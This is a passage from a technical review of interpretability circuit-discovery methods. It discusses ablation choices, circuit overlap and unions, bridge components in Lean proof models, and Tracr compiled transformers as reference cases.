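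Mondorf and colleagues therefore also scored the circuits only at positions where the correct answers for the two operations differ. There, the copy circuit scored 0.01 on swap because it was still copying. It got 16% of the swap answers completely right, probably because copying gives the same answer in those cases, such as when a string begins and ends with the same symbol.

Scoring only the places where the answers differ can also raise a score. The repeat circuit scored 0.92 on copy overall but 1.00 in those places. Copy and repeat first differ after the last symbol of the input, where copy stops and repeat starts the input again. The repeat circuit stopped there when the command was "copy", so it still responds to the command.

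The copy circuit may ignore the command because the researchers ablated the other neurons by replacing each with its average over copy examples. These averages can contain information about the task that the circuit itself lacks. For example, a neuron might have the value 1 when the command is "copy" and 0 when it is "swap". Its average over copy examples is 1, so ablating it changes nothing on the copy task, and the sparsity penalty favors removing it from the circuit. If the command is then "swap", the neuron stays at 1 and the circuit still copies.

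### Does repeat use the copy circuit?

Since repeat is copy done twice, the network might use the same neurons for both. The repeat circuit copied correctly 90% of the time, but the copy circuit never repeated correctly.

This asymmetry is compatible with reuse, because to repeat a string, a network has to return to the beginning after the first pass, a step that copying doesn't require. But if the network reuses its copying neurons, most of them should be in the repeat circuit.

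Only 42% of the copy circuit's neurons are in the repeat circuit, although Mondorf and colleagues describe the copy circuit as "largely embedded" in the others. Judging by the published module sizes, two random circuits with the same number of neurons in each attention and MLP module would overlap by about 31% on this measure. The reverse circuit contains 57% of the copy circuit's neurons, yet it never copied a string correctly. As with CatFish's class and concept circuits, overlap reveals little about what the shared neurons do.

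The choice of ablation also affects the result. Relearning the masks with zero ablation produced a copy circuit whose IoU with the original copy circuit was only 0.19, lower than the 0.27 between the original copy and repeat circuits. The new repeat circuit copied correctly only 1% of the time but echoed correctly 55% of the time, compared with 6% for the original. Whether the repeat circuit "contains" copying therefore depends on the values of the neurons outside it.

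With the ablation method fixed, five searches for the prepend circuit with different random seeds found exactly the same neurons. But each search gave every neuron the same starting value, so this agreement doesn't rule out other circuits that would work equally well.

A necessity test would be more informative. If repeat depends on the copying neurons, ablating them in the full model should stop the model from repeating as well as copying, but operations that don't depend on them should still work. Mondorf and colleagues tested the circuits with the rest of the model ablated, but did not ablate a circuit in the full model.

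### Joining two circuits

The researchers also joined pairs of circuits by keeping every neuron that was in either one. This table shows how often five of these unions gave the right answer:

| Circuits joined | First operation | Second operation | Largest gain on another operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| repeat + reverse | 69% | 10% | echo, from 6% to 78% |
| swap + reverse | 60% | 45% | shift, from 7% to 33% |
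| swap + repeat | 84% | 0% | reverse, from 27% to 56% |
| shift + echo | 56% | 46% | copy, from 83% to 94% |
| reverse + echo | 80% | 6% | swap, from 8% to about 30% |

The gains are relative to the better of the two original circuits. In every row, the union is better at the first operation than at the second, possibly because neurons outside the union take their average values from the first operation.

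The union of the repeat and reverse circuits, for example, includes the whole reverse circuit but can hardly reverse a string. The reverse circuit was trained with the dropped neurons fixed at their average values for reverse, but in the union those neurons are fixed at their average values for repeat. If one of them signals which operation to perform, it now gives the wrong signal.

Joining the same circuits in the opposite order would keep the same neurons but give the dropped ones different values, so the result could behave differently. The order would make no difference with zero ablation. Mondorf and colleagues don't report any pair in both orders, so it is unclear how much of the difference between the two columns comes from the averages and how much from the operations.

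Most surprisingly, the repeat and reverse circuits together can perform echo, even though no sequence of the two operations can. Echo turns four symbols into five, but reversing a string preserves its length and repeating it doubles the length. Combining the swap and reverse operations can't produce a shift either. Starting from A B C D, they can only give A B C D, D B C A, D C B A and A C B D, while a shift gives B C D A.

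Mondorf and colleagues suggest that adding the reverse neurons moves the repeat circuit's activations towards a region where the model can perform a different task. This is possible, but it doesn't explain why the new task should be echo.

A simpler explanation is that the union restores neurons the model normally uses to echo. The full model can already echo, and the command in this test is an instruction to do so. The repeat circuit contains 50% of the echo circuit's neurons and the reverse circuit contains 46%, so their union must contain between 50% and 96% of them. The union is also nearly twice as large as the echo circuit, with about 28% of the model's neurons compared with 15%. To test this explanation, researchers could add as many randomly chosen neurons to the repeat circuit as the union does, matching the number in each module, and check whether the result can echo as well.

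The union might also perform the echo operation by a method that the full model doesn't use, since a mask can create the circuit it finds. The post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* gives further evidence of this problem.

### What would count as composition

Composing two operations means applying one to the result of the other, and the order often matters. Shifting A B C D and then swapping the ends gives A C D B, whereas swapping first and then shifting gives B C A D. A union of two sets of neurons doesn't specify an order, and neither does changing which circuit supplies the averages, since that only changes the values of neurons in neither circuit.

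A more direct test would use nested commands. For "repeat reverse A B C", the model should reverse the string to get C B A and then repeat it to get C B A C B A. If the circuits compose, their union should do this even though neither circuit can alone. Researchers would also need to find the intermediate string C B A inside the network and show that changing it to another string changes the answer accordingly. The masks' training data included nested commands, but only ones that applied the same operation more than once.

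In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) give stronger evidence for composition. They trained a two-layer transformer on problems like "c = 1, b = 17, b + 19 = ?", with addition modulo 59. The network has to look up the value of b and then add 19. It can also receive the numbers directly, as in "17 + 19 = ?", so the researchers could check whether it uses the same part for addition in both cases.

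They found that attention first links each number to the variable before it. In the second layer, attention brings the two numbers needed for the sum to the last position, where an MLP adds them. The activations just before this MLP were nearly the same for a sum with variables and the corresponding sum with plain numbers, but not for different sums.

To isolate the addition part, the researchers then gave the MLP the combined signals that the second attention layer produces for two numbers, without the rest of the sequence. The MLP gave the right answer for 99.94% of all pairs.

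This is much closer to composition than the union results are. One part produces the numbers and a second part adds them. The second part also works on its own when given inputs in the form the first part supplies. The detailed analysis covers only one trained network, although the researchers expect others to work the same way.

### Learning a rule from an example

The model trained on PCFG SET could learn each operation in advance. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, studied a small transformer that has to work out an operation from an example in its prompt. One prompt might contain this information:

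- A = red, B = blue, D = pink
- B S D = pink blue pink
- Question: A S B

The example shows that S gives the second argument, then the first, then the second again, so the answer is "blue red blue". The symbols and operations change from prompt to prompt, so the network can't memorise what S does. The network has two encoder layers and two decoder layers, with eight attention heads of each type per layer. It reached 94% accuracy on new combinations of symbols and rules.

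Tang and colleagues traced the circuit by hand and described its algorithm in three steps:

1. **Unbind.** In the example, attention heads connect each colour to its symbol and to S. Comparing their positions shows that pink comes from the third place in "B S D" and blue from the first. The pattern is therefore "third, first, third".
2. **Rebind.** In the question, A is first and B is third. One head copies these positions to A and B elsewhere in the prompt, and another passes them on to the colours. Red is now marked "first" and blue "third".
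3. **Produce.** The decoder goes through the pattern from step 1. For "third", an output head selects the colour marked "third", which is blue. It then selects red for "first" and blue for the final "third".

The output head selects a colour by comparing a query with each colour's key. The query contains the position the pattern requires, such as "third", and each key contains its colour's position in the question. The head attends most to the colour whose key matches the query.

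### Following the positions through the network

Tang and colleagues started from the output head and worked backwards, using mean ablation to find the heads that supply its queries and keys. They usually ablated all the earlier heads except one and checked whether the output head still attended to the right colour. This works well if several heads carry the same information, because any one of them is enough, but it fails if the output head needs different information from two heads. In those cases, they ablated one head at a time.

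They then tested whether the positions travel along the proposed path. When they ablated both the head that copies positions from the question and a similar head, the next head's output no longer distinguished "first" from "third". Ablating that next head and a similar one disrupted the position information in the output head's keys.

In similar tests on the queries, the encoder head that finds a colour's symbol and the one that finds S were enough on their own to preserve the positions in the example. Ablating either head disrupted the positions, which fits the claim that the network compares two positions to find an argument's place.

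These experiments identify what information is lost and where, but they mainly measure what happens inside the network. Tang and colleagues call the circuit sufficient but don't report how often the model answers correctly when every head outside it is ablated. They also found that removing any single head from the full model did little damage because other heads perform similar functions, as backup heads do in language models.

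### Predicting the new answer

The researchers could also test the proposed algorithm by exchanging the position information for A and B. If the output head selects colours by their positions, it should then swap the two colours. In the example, red would be marked "third" and blue "first", so "blue red blue" should become "red blue red".

Tang and colleagues made this change at the input to the head that copies positions from the question. They left the identities of A and B unchanged and kept the output head's queries fixed. This matters because swapping the symbols in the question itself would give "B S A", which should change the answer of any network that can do the task, whatever its algorithm.

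The output head's attention shifted to the other colour as predicted. Shuffling the position information at random did not produce the same systematic shift.

Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025) argue in an earlier version of the work, *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, that this supports their interpretation because the edit did more than degrade or scramble the head's behaviour. The same reasoning applies to causal abstraction. Many kinds of damage can lower accuracy, but producing a particular new answer requires the edited information to be in the right place and in a form that later components use as the researchers expect.

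If an edit merely makes the network pick each colour at random from four, the network will get a three-colour question wrong 63 times out of 64. That would look like a very successful ablation, but the network would give the particular answer "red blue red" only once in 64 times.

The edit reduced accuracy only from 94% to 76%, so the model still gave the original answer in most cases. On average, the logits of the original colours fell and those of the predicted colours rose. The random shuffle did not systematically produce these changes. Tang and colleagues attribute the incomplete effect to two other output heads that also contribute to the answer.

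There is therefore strong evidence that this pathway uses positions as described, but other pathways also affect the output. The average logits don't show how many of the new errors were exactly the predicted answers, which would help to know.

The researchers also repeated the circuit search in a transformer with three encoder layers, three decoder layers and four heads per layer. They trained it on operations with up to five arguments and answers of up to 16 symbols. They found the same functions, but a single head did two of the jobs that separate heads had done in the first model. Two networks can therefore use the same algorithm with different sets of components.

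The algorithm also works only on a narrow range of inputs. Moving the operation symbol from the middle to the front, as in "S A B" instead of "A S B", reduced accuracy to chance. This is consistent with a circuit that relies on positions, but a network trained only on inputs with the symbol after the first argument might also fail for other reasons.

Tang and colleagues found no separate representation of each operation. Linear probes trained on the network's activations to identify which operation a prompt used did no better than chance. A linear probe can miss information that is encoded nonlinearly, but the result fits the proposed algorithm, in which the same heads handle every operation by applying the pattern from the prompt's example. A researcher who learned one mask per operation, as Mondorf and colleagues did, would probably find largely the same circuit each time.

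## Lean proof steps: are circuits for combined rules made of circuits for single rules?

Mondorf and colleagues joined the circuits for two string operations and tested what the union could do. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, started from the combined task instead. They trained transformers on proofs that need one logical rule and proofs that need several, extracted a circuit for each task, and checked whether the circuit for a combined task consists of components from the single-rule circuits.

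### One rule or two

The tasks use Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The model gets a goal and some statements it may assume, and has to write the next command, called a tactic.

Suppose the model is given hp, a proof of p, and hq, a proof of q. To prove "p and q", it needs only the rule And.intro, which joins two proofs, so the answer is "exact And.intro hp hq". To prove "(p and q) or r" without a proof of r, it has to prove "p and q" and then apply Or.inl, which turns a proof of the left side into a proof of the whole. The answer is "exact Or.inl (And.intro hp hq)". The names vary between problems, and each problem includes an irrelevant assumption as a distractor.

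Four tasks need a single rule: AND, OR using the left side, OR using the right side, and identity, where the goal is already among the assumptions. Five tasks combine rules:

| Combined task | Goal | Single-rule circuits used for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| AND-OR | (p and q) or r | AND, OR-left |
| OR-AND | (p or q) and r | AND, OR-left |
| AND-OR-AND | (p and q) or (r and s) | AND, OR-left |
| NESTED-AND | (p and q) and r | AND, identity |
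| NESTED-OR | (p or q) or r | OR-left, identity |

The main model has 8 layers and about 416 million parameters. Sheng and Fu trained a dense version and four weight-sparse versions, in which 25% to 90% of the weights were fixed at zero, using three random seeds for each. They first used supervised training on correct answers, then reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own successful attempts. The reinforcement learning used only combined tasks. Average accuracy over all nine tasks was 59% to 74% after supervised training and 93% to 99% after reinforcement learning.

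The models worked reliably only on problems in the usual format. In the dense and 75%-sparse versions, average accuracy after reinforcement learning was 95.8% on that format, but 2.9% when the goal came before the assumptions and 0.4% on more deeply nested goals. An "AND circuit" in these models is therefore a circuit for writing AND proofs in a familiar format, and may not contain a general rule for "and".

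### Models with most weights set to zero

Sheng and Fu used weight-sparse models because circuits in these models tend to be smaller and easier to inspect. The training method comes from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). After every training step, it sets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. Each neuron then has few connections, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many components.

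Gao and colleagues trained such models on Python code and learned masks for 20 simple tasks. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark had 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects the opening mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string. The circuits passed necessity and sufficiency tests with mean ablation.

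The evidence is stronger for one of these circuits, which decides how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a longer list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake, and the complete model did make that mistake on longer lists. Their prediction would probably have failed if the mask had merely created a new circuit.

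Other evidence on sparse models is mixed. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights could be interpreted individually, far more than in dense models. But *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicated Gao and colleagues' main results and still found signs that the circuits differ from the model's real computation. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found that circuits in pruned vision transformers were slightly larger than in the dense model, and at 90% sparsity they were also slightly less faithful.

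Sheng and Fu's models are also much less sparse than the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues, which kept about one weight in 1,000. A 75%-sparse model keeps one in four. The Lean circuits contain thousands of components, so nobody could read them off a diagram the way one can with the quotation-mark circuit.

### Three kinds of circuit

Sheng and Fu extracted three kinds of circuit from the same models:

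- The **core circuit** is a learned mask over attention-output channels and MLP neurons. The search keeps the mask that best preserves correct answers when everything outside it is ablated, and uses a combination of loss and circuit size only to break ties.
- The **extended support graph** uses the same approach but also includes the components that read information from the residual stream, route it through attention and write it back.
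- The **fixed-loss pruning graph** ranks this wider set of components and keeps the smallest number from the top of the ranking whose loss stays within a chosen limit.

Raising the limit from 0.04 to 0.20 reduced the average size of the fixed-loss pruning graph from 62,173 nodes to 40,566. A core circuit can't contain a query component, because the search for one covers only outputs and neurons. Two researchers could therefore report different circuits for the same model and task without either making a mistake.

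### Do two models share a circuit?

Sheng and Fu compared the dense model with the 75%-sparse one after reinforcement learning, using the ten highest-scoring groups of edges in each. A group contains edges in the same layer that connect the same types of component and have the same relation to the single-rule circuits. On problems that both models solved, the average IoU was 0.163. The IoU was 0.666 for the ten attention heads with the most important edges running through them. The models seemed to use the same heads with different connections.

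But the result for heads depended on how the program handled ties. It scored each head by counting edges, so many heads had the same score, and it broke ties by the heads' order in the network's numbering. Suppose 100 heads tie for first place in both models. A program that takes the first ten will choose the same ten in each, for an IoU of 1, even though the other 90 scored just as high. If it picks ten at random for each model, the two sets will share about one head, and the IoU will be about 0.05.

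When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, without changing the circuits or scores, the IoU for heads fell from 0.666 to 0.028. With ten heads in each set, this means the sets went from sharing about eight heads to sharing about one head for every two comparisons.

The original rule also gave an IoU of 0.95 between 90%-sparse models trained from different random seeds. This should have been a warning, because heads with the same number in such models need not have the same function. For the same reason, the low IoU after random tie-breaking doesn't show that the models use different algorithms.

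Sheng and Fu tested the heads directly, and the result was consistent with the lower figure. They ablated each of the 1,024 heads separately and ranked them by the effect on the model's loss. The top ten heads in the dense model and the top ten in the sparse model had an average IoU of 0.006, about what random choices would give.

The overlap between edge groups is low too, and may be no better than chance. Random sets of groups had an IoU of 0.126, below the observed 0.163. But when the random draws favoured groups with high scores in each model, the expected IoU rose to 0.155, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

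Chance also explains an apparent effect of depth. The IoU between dense and sparse models that had received only supervised training was about 0.14 with eight layers and 0.41 with four. The four-layer models have fewer groups to choose from, so the IoU expected by chance also rose, from about 0.15 to 0.39.

We should expect dense and sparse circuits to differ somewhat. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further to make its attention sparse, and the circuits before and after this training overlapped by only about 40 to 50%.

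Circuit size was more stable than circuit membership. Treating a head's query and key as two nodes instead of one hardly changed the share of components in each kind of circuit, and it didn't change the ranking of training conditions by circuit size. Sheng and Fu recommend reporting which kind of circuit was extracted, the extraction rule and threshold, how queries and keys were represented, the level at which circuits were compared, and any controls that limit the claim. Their result for heads is a good reason to report the tie-breaking rule too.

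### Is the union of single-rule circuits enough?

If the AND-OR circuit is just the AND and OR circuits together, their union should be able to do the combined task. Sheng and Fu kept only this union and ablated everything else. For comparison, they kept the union of single-rule circuits that did not match the task, or random components of the same number and type. The table shows the share of correct predictions that survived, averaged over the five combined tasks:

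| Kind of circuit | Model | Matching rules | Other rules | Random components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | dense | 0.926 | 0.774 | 0.298 |
| Core | 75% sparse | 0.920 | 0.722 | 0.332 |
| Extended support | dense | 0.859 | 0.719 | 0.110 |
| Extended support | 75% sparse | 0.884 | 0.680 | 0.095 |
| Fixed-loss pruning | dense | 0.937 | 0.893 | 0.133 |
| Fixed-loss pruning | 75% sparse | 0.956 | 0.830 | 0.092 |

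The union of the matching single-rule circuits preserves most predictions, but so does a union of circuits for the wrong rules. The wrong union gives about two-thirds of the matching union's improvement over random components for core circuits in the sparse model, and about 95% of it for fixed-loss pruning graphs in the dense model. The strength of the evidence that the union contains the right rules therefore depends heavily on the kind of circuit.

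Sheng and Fu suggest that circuits for different rules share components that handle the common format. For example, all the answers begin with "exact", so a circuit for any rule has to produce that word. CatFish's overlap figures did not control for these shared components.

In speech models, too, *CircuitTree* (2026) finds that simple unions fail because of interference between circuits and "density domination", which presumably means that the circuit with more components overwhelms the other. It therefore joins circuits with an algorithm that adjusts for density. The combined circuits could transcribe short English syllables, which none of the individual circuits had been trained to do.

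### Removing the bridge components

Sheng and Fu call a component a "bridge" if it is in a combined-task circuit but in none of the corresponding single-rule circuits. For example, if the AND-OR circuit is {A, B, C, D, E}, the AND circuit is {A, B} and the OR circuit is {C, F}, then D and E are bridge components. The bridge fraction is the share of the combined circuit's components that are bridges, which is 2/5 in this example.

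If a combined circuit were only the union of its parts, there would be no bridge components, or at least none that mattered. Sheng and Fu tested this by mean-ablating all the bridge components in a core circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact. An answer counted as correct only if the model predicted every token correctly, given the correct tokens before it. The table shows accuracy before and after:

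| Task | Sparse, reinforcement learning | Dense, reinforcement learning | Sparse, supervised only | Dense, supervised only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND-OR | 1.000 → 0.930 | 0.535 → 0.535 | 0.855 → 0.855 | 0.535 → 0.535 |
| OR-AND | 0.995 → 0.940 | 0.990 → 0.770 | 0.995 → 0.985 | 1.000 → 0.620 |
| AND-OR-AND | 0.990 → 0.460 | 0.535 → 0.045 | 0.850 → 0.845 | 0.535 → 0.360 |
| NESTED-AND | 0.995 → 0.405 | 0.995 → 0.990 | 0.995 → 0.000 | 0.995 → 0.000 |
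| NESTED-OR | 0.975 → 0.295 | 0.300 → 0.300 | 0.700 → 0.700 | 0.305 → 0.300 |

In the 75%-sparse model after reinforcement learning, accuracy fell by 5.5 to 68 percentage points on all five combined tasks. Accuracy on the corresponding single-rule tasks stayed at 0.995 or above. In the other three models, accuracy fell by no more than one point in nine of the 15 results.

The stable single-rule accuracy is mostly to be expected. The single-rule circuits were chosen because they preserve the answers when everything else is ablated. Bridge components are by definition outside these circuits, so removing them should do little harm to the single-rule tasks. The drops in accuracy on the combined tasks are more informative, because the definition of a bridge component doesn't guarantee them.

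These drops in accuracy are hard to reconcile with the success of the unions. Keeping only the union of single-rule circuits also removes the bridge components, yet it preserved 92% of predictions in the sparse model. Removing the bridge components alone left an average accuracy of only 61%. The figures are not directly comparable, because the two tests cover different sets of trained models and may score answers differently. Removing only the bridge components also leaves other components outside the union in place, and these may interfere with it.

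Sheng and Fu also compared bridge components with an equal number of non-bridge components with the same type, layer and range of mask scores. In the sparse reinforcement-learning model, ablating the non-bridge components reduced accuracy on combined tasks to at most 8.5% and on single-rule tasks to at most 41%. Ablating the matching bridge components left accuracy on combined tasks between 79% and 97%. Combined tasks therefore seem to depend mostly on components that the single-rule tasks also need, while the bridge components have a smaller but more specific effect.

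The paper's summary score for this comparison can be misleading. For bridge and non-bridge components separately, it takes the drop in accuracy on the combined task minus the average drop on the single-rule tasks. It then subtracts the non-bridge result from the bridge result. For AND-OR in the dense reinforcement-learning model, the score is +46.5 points, although ablating the bridge components had no effect. The score is high because ablating the non-bridge components reduced accuracy more on the single-rule tasks, where it had been 100%, than on AND-OR, where it had been only 53.5%.

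### What the extra components might do

Bridge components may combine the rules. A model that can write And.intro and Or.inl separately still has to decide which goes inside the other. The best evidence for this role comes from NESTED-AND, which uses the AND rule twice. Removing its bridge components reduced accuracy from 99.5% to zero in both supervised models.

But bridge components might only write opening brackets. In Sheng and Fu's examples, every combined answer contains brackets and no single-rule answer does. Such components would be absent from the single-rule circuits, and removing them would ruin every combined answer. Checking which token goes wrong first after the ablation would help distinguish these explanations.

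Many bridge components may do nothing. The dense reinforcement-learning model had 53,950 of them for AND-OR, about two-thirds of the 81,920 channels and neurons that a core circuit can include. Removing them all left accuracy unchanged at 53.5%. Since the search prioritizes correct answers over a smaller circuit, it can leave in many components that do nothing. If two components do the same job, the search might also select one for the single rule and the other for the combined task, and the second would count as a bridge.

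Extracting the circuit for a single rule twice would show how many "bridge" components appear when there is nothing to combine. As a rough comparison, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) searched for circuits on datasets that simply mixed examples of two tasks, and found that 1 to 12% of the edges in the resulting circuits were in neither single-task circuit.

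Sheng and Fu found higher bridge fractions than this in some of their models. In another experiment, with more varied problem formats, they compared models whose supervised training moved from single rules to combined rules with models trained on only one of these types. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on combined tasks by 25 and 31 points in the two groups trained on both types, which had bridge fractions of 34% and 16%. The other groups gained 4 to 18 points and had bridge fractions of at most 5.4%.

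Sheng and Fu present this as an association, and it is weak, since the larger gain came with the smaller bridge fraction. Circuit size may also explain part of the pattern. The combined-task circuits in the other groups included 71 to 78% of all possible components. If the single-rule circuits were similarly large, their union would cover nearly the whole network and leave little room for a bridge. The combined-task circuits in the models that had started with single rules alone are mostly circuits for a task those models can't do, since they still solved only about 5% of combined problems after reinforcement learning.

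## Tracr: circuits in compiled transformers

Sheng and Fu knew which rules each Lean proof needed, but not how their models applied them. With a compiled transformer, researchers also know the algorithm, because the weights come from a program that a person wrote. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) introduced Tracr, a compiler that produces such weights, partly so that researchers could check interpretability methods against a known answer.

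### From a program to weights

Tracr compiles programs written in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a language that Weiss and colleagues designed in 2021 to describe what transformers can compute. RASP has two kinds of instruction, which match the two kinds of transformer layer. An elementwise operation changes the value at each position without using values from other positions, as an MLP layer does. A select-aggregate operation moves information between positions, as an attention head does. "Select" compares every pair of positions and marks the pairs that meet a condition, and "aggregate" averages a value over the marked positions.

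The X-Proportion program calculates, at each position, what share of the tokens so far are "x". It has three lines, shown here with their results for the input x a c x:

| Line of the program | Component | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `is_x = (tokens == "x")` | first MLP layer (MLP 0) | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` | queries and keys of the head in the second attention layer (Attn 1.0) | each position selects itself and all earlier ones |
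| `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` | values and output of the same head | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |

At the third position, for example, the head attends equally to the first three tokens. Their values of `is_x` are 1, 0 and 0, so the average is 1/3.

To compile a program, Tracr first represents it as a graph and lists every value each variable could take, which is possible because the vocabulary and maximum input length are fixed. It then converts each operation into a ready-made MLP or attention block and orders the blocks so that each comes after the ones it depends on. Tracr multiplies the attention scores by 100 before the softmax to make attention behave like RASP's all-or-nothing selection. The selected positions then share nearly all the attention equally.

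Finally, Tracr gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream and never reuses them for another variable. Lindner and colleagues' X-Proportion model has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input (the tokens, their positions and a constant), one holds `is_x` and one holds the answer. Tracr's transformers always alternate attention and MLP layers, starting with attention, so the model has two of each, although its first attention layer and second MLP layer do nothing.

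### Three searches for the same circuit

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC and two other methods on X-Proportion and a second Tracr model, Reverse. Reverse has three layers and turns a list such as 0 3 2 1 into 1 2 3 0. ACDC worked backwards from the output, as it does on language models, and removed edges whose effect fell below a threshold.

The second method, subnetwork probing, learns a mask over nodes such as attention heads and MLP layers. The original version also trained a probe to read linguistic information from the masked network. Conmy and colleagues dropped the probe and trained the mask to preserve the network's performance on the task while keeping few nodes. They also made the mask blend each node's normal activation with its corrupted one, so a dropped node takes its corrupted value instead of zero.

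The third method, head importance scoring, ranks nodes with a gradient estimate. For a node C, the score is the average over the inputs of

|(C(x) − C(x′)) · ∂F/∂C(x)|

where x is the clean input, x′ is the corrupted one and F measures performance on the task. This is essentially the estimate that edge attribution patching later used for edges. The method keeps the k nodes with the highest scores.

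Conmy and colleagues wanted to compare edges, but the last two methods choose nodes. They therefore counted every edge between two chosen nodes as part of the circuit. The reference circuits had 10 edges for X-Proportion and 15 for Reverse. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for each method:

| Model | Ablation used in the search | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | Head importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
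| X-Proportion | resample | 0.679 | 0.525 | 0.679 |
| X-Proportion | zero | 1.000 | 0.829 | 0.679 |
| Reverse | resample | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.577 |
| Reverse | zero | 1.000 | 0.801 | 0.577 |

With zero ablation, ACDC found both circuits exactly, and it did so at any threshold above zero. With resample ablation, none of the methods did well. (The paper's main text ranks ACDC first on Reverse, but its table for resample ablation puts head importance scoring well ahead.)

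ACDC can get a score of 0.2, which looks worse than random guessing, without favoring the wrong edges. Conmy and colleagues drew the ROC curves pessimistically, giving a method no credit between the circuits it actually returned. If a search finds 3 of the 15 reference edges and no wrong ones, and finds nothing more until it includes the whole network, its score is 3/15, or 0.2.

Conmy and colleagues preferred resample ablation as the more realistic choice, but it was still unclear why, judging by its scores, it seemed to fail on the simplest networks they tested.

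### An edge that carries only position

Miller and colleagues traced the problem to the reference circuit. In X-Proportion, the important edges connect only four nodes: the input, MLP 0, Attn 1.0 and the output. The program shows what each edge carries:

| Edge | Information the program uses | Needed under zero ablation | Needed under resample ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input → MLP 0 | which token is at each position | yes | yes |
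| MLP 0 → Attn 1.0 | whether that token is "x" | yes | yes |
| Input → Attn 1.0 | the positions themselves | yes | no |
| Attn 1.0 → output | the proportion | yes | yes |

One of their examples shows why the third edge is different. The correct outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5 for the clean input y x z x w, and 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1/5 for the corrupted input z w w y x.

If we resample the edge from MLP 0 to Attn 1.0, the head receives `is_x` from the corrupted input, which is 0 0 0 0 1 instead of 0 1 0 1 0. It then gives the answers for the corrupted input, so the edge clearly matters.

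If we instead resample the edge from the input to Attn 1.0, the head receives the positions from the corrupted input. These positions are the same in both inputs, so the head gets the same information as before and the answers don't change. ACDC is therefore right to remove this edge.

Under zero ablation, the edge is necessary because ablating it removes the position information. The head then cannot distinguish earlier tokens from later ones, so it produces the same output at every position.

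Conmy and colleagues tested searches that used resample ablation against reference circuits containing the edges that are necessary under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues redrew both reference circuits to contain only the edges that matter under resample ablation, all three methods recovered them perfectly.

The reanalysis also changed two of the methods, so that subnetwork probing learned a mask for each edge and head importance scoring gave each edge its own score. A method that chooses nodes and then adds every edge between them has to include the position edge in X-Proportion, because the input and Attn 1.0 are both essential nodes. In Conmy and colleagues' zero-ablation results, this conversion lowered subnetwork probing's score on both models from a perfect 1.000 for nodes to about 0.8 for edges. The two methods' perfect scores in the reanalysis therefore reflect both the new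 reference and the change to edge-level methods. ACDC had always worked with edges, so its improvement should come mainly from the new reference.

The explanation also fits ACDC's score of 0.2 on Reverse. To reverse a list of fixed length, the network must compute where each token should go, but this depends only on position, so it is the same for every list. Only the path that carries the tokens varies between inputs, and that path could easily account for just 3 of the 15 edges.

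### Why the algorithm does not settle the circuit

The X-Proportion model has two correct circuits, one with the position edge and one without, even though its program is only three lines long and the component that performs each line is known. Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly determines the task. With zero ablation, the circuit has to work out positions and count x's, while resample ablation supplies the positions, so the circuit only has to count.

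Even "resample ablation" is not specific enough, because the result depends on which corrupted inputs the researchers use. Conmy and colleagues noticed that ACDC missed components that depend only on position. To fix this, their appendix describes scrambling the position information in the corrupted inputs. Position then differs between the clean and corrupted runs, so resampling should make the position edge necessary again. It is unclear whether the runs that produced the low scores included this change.

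The same choice arises in language models. If researchers want the circuit for supplying "Mary" to include whatever makes GPT-2 predict a name at all, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation. If they take that for granted and want to know how the model selects the right name, mean ablation is better. The difference is harder to notice than in Tracr models because the program isn't known. When Mondorf and colleagues switched from mean to zero ablation and got a very different copy circuit, they couldn't look up which neurons carried information that was constant across the examples.

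Low overlap with a reference circuit is therefore evidence against a method only if the reference and the search use the same ablation. The smaller circuit is also easy to misread, because it contains the head but not the edge that supplies the positions. A researcher who took it as a complete description of the algorithm would miss the second line of the program and could not explain how the head determines which tokens came earlier.

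### Later recoveries with learned masks

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, learned a mask for each edge from the start. (Their method, Edge Pruning, is unrelated to the CatFish intervention of the same name.) During training, an edge passes on

z · (clean activation) + (1 − z) · (corrupted activation)

where z is the edge's mask value, between 0 and 1. At z = 1 the edge works normally, and at z = 0 it is fully ablated. As in other mask methods, training favours circuits that are both faithful and small.

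An ordinary transformer can't run this calculation, because its components read only the total in the residual stream. Masking single edges requires giving each component its own mixture of earlier outputs. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore stored all earlier outputs separately and built each component's input from them, which takes more memory.

They also found it hard to remove enough of the network with edge masks alone, so they added a mask for each node, which can switch off all the node's outgoing edges at once.

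Edge Pruning recovered the circuits for X-Proportion and Reverse perfectly. Bhaskar and colleagues followed Conmy and colleagues in using zero ablation for this test, so the search matched the original reference circuits, but they used resample ablation on GPT-2 small. Mondorf and colleagues' mask method also passed its check on compiled transformers.

These tests cover few algorithms, since Conmy, Miller, Bhaskar and their colleagues all used the same two programs. TracrBench, a collection of compiled transformers, allows a wider test. Its 121 RASP programs also appear in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026).

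### Statistical tests of hand-coded and discovered circuits

Compiled models can also check the tests that researchers apply to circuits. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, defined three strict tests:

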